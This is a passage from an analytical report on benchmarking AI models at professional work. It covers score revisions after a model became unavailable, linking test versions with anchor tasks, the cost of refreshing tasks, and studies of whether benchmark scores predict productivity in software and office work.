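Models can also become unavailable during a test. On 6 July 2026, Import AI (2026) reported that Fable 5 had scored 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the interruption to export controls.

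The restriction also disrupted the coding test that included GLM5.2. Its builders had finished 1,250 runs of Fable 5 at its default setting when they lost access, so they couldn't try the higher reasoning settings. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models.

By 21 July, the Center for AI Safety had changed Fable 5's score to 15.8%. Its updated announcement doesn't mention the missing projects, but the percentages are precise enough to work out how many projects succeeded:

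| Result | Successes | Projects | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published score | 35 | 218 | 16.1% |
| If all 22 missing projects had failed | 35 | 240 | 14.6% |
| If all 22 had succeeded | 57 | 240 | 23.8% |
| Revised score | 38 | 240 | 15.8% |

The most likely explanation for the revision is that the model succeeded on three of the last 22 projects. That would account for the change exactly, and a model with a 16.1% success rate would be expected to complete three or four out of 22. Evaluators could also have reached 38 by changing some of their earlier decisions.

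The Center handled the incomplete test well by publishing the worst case of 14.6%, which was still far above the next model's score, and stating that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. If the missing projects had all been animations, the first score might have been much further from the final one.

Developers also retire models, and then nobody can run them on new tasks. Evaluators should therefore save every deliverable, so that graders can at least mark the old work again if the standard changes.

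### Linking versions with anchor tasks

Anchor tasks make it possible to compare a new model with one that is no longer available, because the old model has already done them. The calculation often uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing for the chance that a test-taker succeeds on a task:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. If a model scores 50% on the old tasks and the new ones are 0.8 units harder, its expected score falls to 1/(1 + exp(0.8)), or about 31%, with no change in its ability. The size of the drop depends on the starting score:

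| Score on the old tasks | Expected score on tasks 0.8 units harder |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 90% |

Evaluators therefore can't convert scores by subtracting the same number of points from every model. They have to find out how much harder the new tasks are, which they can do by turning the formula around:

ability − difficulty = ln(P/(1 − P))

Suppose model A scored 50% on the old version and is no longer available. The new version has 150 new tasks and keeps 50 old ones as anchors, which are as hard on average as the rest of the old tasks. Model B scores 62% on the anchors and 42% on the new tasks.

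1. Set the difficulty of the old tasks at 0. Model A's ability is then also 0, because it scored 50%.
2. Model B's ability is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49.
3. On the new tasks, B's ability minus their difficulty is ln(0.42/0.58), or about −0.32. The new tasks are therefore about 0.81 units harder than the old ones (0.49 + 0.32).
4. Model A would be expected to score about 31% on the new tasks.

B is about 11 points better than A on the same tasks, but someone who compared A's 50% with B's 42% would think that AI had become worse.

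This link is imprecise if it depends on one model. With 50 anchors and 150 new tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference in difficulty is about ±0.66 units, almost as large as the difference itself. Running ten models on the new version would reduce the margin to about ±0.2 if the Rasch model fits.

The statistical model uses a single ability to explain success on every task. That assumption is doubtful if the old tasks are mostly memos and the new ones mostly spreadsheets, because an AI model can improve at one and not the other. Anchors should therefore cover the same mix of work as the whole test.

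Leaked anchors are a more serious problem because they exaggerate progress. If a leak raised B's score on the anchors from 62% to 75%, the new tasks would appear 1.42 units harder, and A's expected score on them would fall to about 19%. B's lead would look like 23 points instead of 11. Evaluators can check whether a few anchors have suddenly become much easier than the others and remove any that have. Anchors whose answers depend on a law that has changed need the same check.

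Evaluators can also link versions by testing the same model on both. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5% on the original APEX-Agents and 65.8% on version 1.1, so the new version was about 0.92 log-odds units easier for it. If the same shift applies to other models, the best score when the original launched, 24.0%, would be equivalent to about 44% on version 1.1, where the top score is now 82.4%. The estimate is rough because it relies on one model, and a change of scaffold or judge can look like a change in difficulty.

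Epoch's Capabilities Index uses similar overlaps to combine benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on a set of maths contest problems and 19% on FrontierMath. On the Rasch scale, FrontierMath was about 2.7 units harder for that model.

The same scale can give a rough idea of how long a test will last. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by about 1.3 units between July and November 2026, from 15.8% to 41.3%. If that pace continued, it would pass 70% in March 2027 and 90% in July. This projection relies on only two scores, and changes in working conditions may explain part of the rise. Still, if a harder version would take six months to build, starting now would be sensible.

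### Epoch's repeated test

Few professional tests seem to replace their tasks on a published schedule. The closest current example is the Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch's test of its own work, although Epoch doesn't appear to have set dates for future rounds.

Epoch expanded the test from three tasks in February 2026 to 11 in October, all based on work its staff do regularly. In November, Hong reported another round with newer models.

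Other employers could copy this procedure with fairly little work because their staff produce new material all the time. A report that someone finished last week comes with a real request, real files and a reference deliverable, and it is too recent to be in any current model's training data. The employer mainly has to write a rubric and remove anything confidential.

Changing the tasks to follow the organisation's work makes scores harder to compare over time. With only 11 tasks, Epoch couldn't keep enough of them unchanged to link scores precisely between versions, so its results on individual tasks are more useful than the trend in its average score.

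### What an update costs

Writing good tasks takes many hours. Deng and colleagues spent about 1,200 person-hours on their 120 finance tasks, or ten hours each. That time included removing personal details, assembling files, writing reference answers and rubrics, and having experts check one another's work.

Past projects can be much cheaper. The Remote Labor Index paid freelancers an average of $41 per project. It kept only 240 of 550, so at that rate, getting 60 usable projects would mean buying about 138, for roughly $5,700 plus the cost of review. Brand and Burnham caution that low pay may give people little reason to make tasks realistic.

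The cost of running models varies even more. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on coding tasks the day after its release, spending $75 on 63 runs, or about $1.20 per run. Deng and colleagues' agents used between 116,000 and 326,000 tokens per finance task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a finance task would cost between about $1 and $13, depending on the number of tokens and the mix of input and output.

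Multimedia projects can cost far more. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects and caps spending at $50 for each, so testing a model can cost up to $12,000 before human grading. The cap was $30 at launch, for a maximum of $7,200 per model, and $150 for Fable 5, for a maximum of $36,000.

Suppose the builders of a 240-task test replace a quarter of its tasks and run three models on the new version. Experts and graders earn $100 an hour, checking an old task takes half an hour, and three graders spend an hour each on every deliverable. The pay and times are assumptions, though GDPval's comparisons took over an hour on average.

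| Item | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing 60 new tasks | 600 hours | $60,000 |
| Checking the other 180 tasks | 90 hours | $9,000 |
| Running three models | 720 runs at up to $50 | Up to $36,000 |
| Grading the results | 2,160 hours | $216,000 |
| **Total** | | **Up to $321,000** |

Grading accounts for about two-thirds of the total cost. Scale Labs says manual grading is slow and expensive enough to make frequent testing difficult. If each grader needed only 20 minutes per deliverable, the total would fall to $177,000. Automated judges could save even more where they are accurate enough.

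Using AI to help write the tasks would save much less. Adamczewski's best guess, which he calls very uncertain, is that AI doubles the speed of his work on benchmarks. Halving the 600 hours of writing would save $30,000, or about 9% of the total.

Under the same assumptions, each additional model costs up to $84,000 to run and grade, which is more than the 60 new tasks cost. Builders with a small budget could therefore grade only the most important new models and spend the savings on replacing old tasks. Burnham also suggests releasing a small, hard sample first and seeing how models do before building the rest. If models solve the sample easily, the builders will have paid for perhaps ten tasks instead of 240.

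## Whether scores predict results at work

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome that the test didn't measure. For a professional-task evaluation, that outcome might be the hours a law firm saves or the number of errors its clients find.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, also looks for incremental validity, meaning that a score adds information beyond a general measure of the model's capability. This standard is hard to meet because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, including GDPval. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the main factor behind the scores closely followed release dates. The four benchmarks of economic work didn't form a distinct group.

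If a firm's output rose each time it switched to a newer model, GDPval scores would seem to predict the rise, but so would exam scores or release dates. Zhu's analysis covers only how scores relate to one another, so it doesn't show whether they predict results at work.

### The study that would show it

A convincing study would have four steps:

1. Score at least ten models on the test, including several released around the same time.
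2. Randomly assign the models to comparable offices for several months.
3. Record outcomes chosen in advance, such as hours per finished job, corrections and complaints.
4. Check whether the models with higher scores led to better outcomes, and whether the scores predicted those outcomes better than release dates did.

The correlation between scores and outcomes would have to be above about 0.55 with 13 models, or 0.88 with five, to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. A study that gave some of a firm's offices a weaker model for months could test the link, but few firms would agree to that, and nobody appears to have published such a study for a professional-task evaluation. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the real-world outcomes they are supposed to represent.

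*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether scores predict results at work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short tasks from their professions, either without AI or with one of 13 randomly assigned models. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. For the analytical and writing tasks, they also graded the models' own unedited answers, which allows a check of whether a model's grade predicts how well people work with it.

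In one experiment, a model's score when working alone didn't predict the quality of the work people did with it. The weaker models scored about 3.5 alone and the strongest scored up to about 6, but people with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. People without AI averaged 3.52. Participants improved the weak models' answers but made the strong models' answers worse. A grade of 5 doubled their pay, so many of those with the strongest models would have earned more by submitting the model's answer unedited.

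Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. The tasks took only 26 minutes on average, and participants used a basic chat window with limited tools. People who work with a model for months may learn when to leave its answers unchanged.

### Code that passes tests but not review

The evidence is richest in software, where developers' systems record every change. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, models fix real problems from open-source projects, and a fix passes if it satisfies automated tests. In a real project, maintainers (the people responsible for the code) also have to accept the fix.

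The evaluator METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, without telling them who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

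Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written. GPT-5 had much weaker code quality than Anthropic's models, so two models with similar test scores could create very different amounts of work for maintainers.

The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap is probably out of date. But newer models' test scores would have the same weakness, because automated tests don't check everything that maintainers care about.

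### How much faster developers work

METR (2026) has also run two trials of developers' speed. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. In the early 2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a forecaster relying on that score would probably have expected a speed-up.

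METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of developers said they didn't submit some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

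Leaving out even a few tasks can hide most of the time AI saves. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but could be done in 2 with AI. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that each take 4 hours by hand and 3.8 with AI. AI would save 35% of the time on all ten tasks, but only 5% on the nine that the developer submits.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant AI and randomising which model they get. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Researchers could use this design to test whether scores predict results at work if they extended it to many models and tasks. Two models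 are too few because even a useless test would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

Surveys are cheaper than trials but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard for a project that has little need for one. Even the lower figures could be too high, since developers in the first speed trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

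### From more code to more software

Individual developers can work faster without their company producing much more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company that set a goal in June 2025 of doubling pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer. By April 2026, the monthly average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

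AI may not have caused all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was about 1.5 times. This method leaves out benefits that reached all developers at once, so the effect on the whole company could be between 1.5 and 2.1 times.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but reviewers checked the code less thoroughly. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The reversal rate can also miss defects that surface much later.

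The study period included the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which reviewers at the time considered major advances in coding. AI users had no detectable extra gain over non-users after either release. This is only weak evidence that benchmark scores don't predict results at work, because few developers still worked without AI by then and the company's records don't show who used which model.

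Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to finished software. They compared over 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents:

| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
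| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The developers chose whether to adopt AI, and the data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests a doubling of pull requests, like the one He and colleagues found, could lead to a much smaller increase in finished products.

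Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to "weak links". Each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. A simple version of their model, which gives the two inputs equal weight, is:

output = (0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A is the output that AI increases, H is human effort, and ρ depends on how easily one can replace the other. Their estimate of this substitutability, 0.25, gives ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If human effort stays at 1, the results are:

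| AI-assisted output (A) | Final output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 |

In this example, even unlimited code would raise final output by only 26% unless people also became faster at the remaining work. A coding benchmark mainly measures how well AI can increase the amount of code, so it may predict the number of commits well but the number of releases badly.

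### Delegating and checking

Brand and Burnham made a related argument about office work in February 2026. They expect progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but they don't think high scores would mean AI can automate whole jobs. Each benchmark task is already defined and isolated from the company's wider policies, processes and strategy. A model could therefore do every task well while people still had to decide what needed doing, explain it and check the result. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

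The software evidence partly supports this, since reviewers' workloads doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied. But the company also automated much of the checking. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Checking may therefore not remain a human job. However, a company can also automate reviews because its staff can't keep up, even if the automated reviews aren't good enough yet.

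Usefulness may also rise unevenly with scores. Hong and colleagues expect much more economic impact once models fully meet the standard for a task, because staff can then hand it over. A rise from 65% to 90% of the requirements might therefore change little compared with the final rise to 100%. A forecaster who assumes that each point has the same effect would miss this difference.

Realistic tests may well understate AI's usefulness, because they give the model a task designed for a person, whereas a firm can redesign the work around the model. He and colleagues note that the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganised their work and staff learned new skills.

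In one study, developers produced about 12% more when they first adopted AI, and most of the later gain came as they used it more. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer codebases but by only about 12% in older ones, and managers who had written little code before increased their output by about 86%. A test that gives a model one ready-made task can't measure these changes.

However, this company had a generous AI budget and strongly encouraged employees to use AI, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound. The developers in the GitHub study were also free to change how they worked, yet releases rose by only 30%. So reorganisation is a good reason to expect larger gains later, but there is little evidence that it has already produced them on a large scale. Both views could be right, because Brand and Burnham describe what high scores would mean for jobs much like today's,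 while the opposing view is about jobs that firms haven't designed yet.

### The model, the professional and the organisation

| What researchers measure | Typical evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | GDPval, Remote Labor Index | How people use or change its work |
| The model with a professional | Merali's experiment, METR's speed trials | Bottlenecks elsewhere in the organisation |
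| The whole organisation | Records of releases, sales or errors | How much of the change AI caused |

Results can be better or worse when people work with a model than when the model works alone. In Merali's experiment, people improved the work of weak models but made the work of strong models worse. Doctors using AI likewise scored below the best models working alone. Many pupils given an AI tutor hardly used it.

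Anthropic is an example of how different the figures for a whole organisation can be. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the quality of the code hasn't changed, though some of his colleagues disagree.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at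 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Although METR set out to measure a whole organisation, the result still depends largely on benchmark scores.

As with legal tools, a buyer should test the AI together with staff if they will check its work, and test it alone if nobody will. For a tool that staff will use, published scores can narrow the choice to two or three models. The buyer can then assign these models to staff at random for a few weeks and record the total time per job, including corrections.

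The evidence a regulator needs depends on the decision. Approving an AI that prescribes without a doctor requires evidence about the system acting alone, especially its rare, severe errors. For a chatbot that advises the public, the regulator needs trials with members of the public.

Forecasters of economic growth or employment need results from whole organisations and an estimate of how long firms take to reorganise. METR advises them to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several. A forecaster who assumed software releases would grow as fast as commits would have overestimated the increase in releases sixfold.
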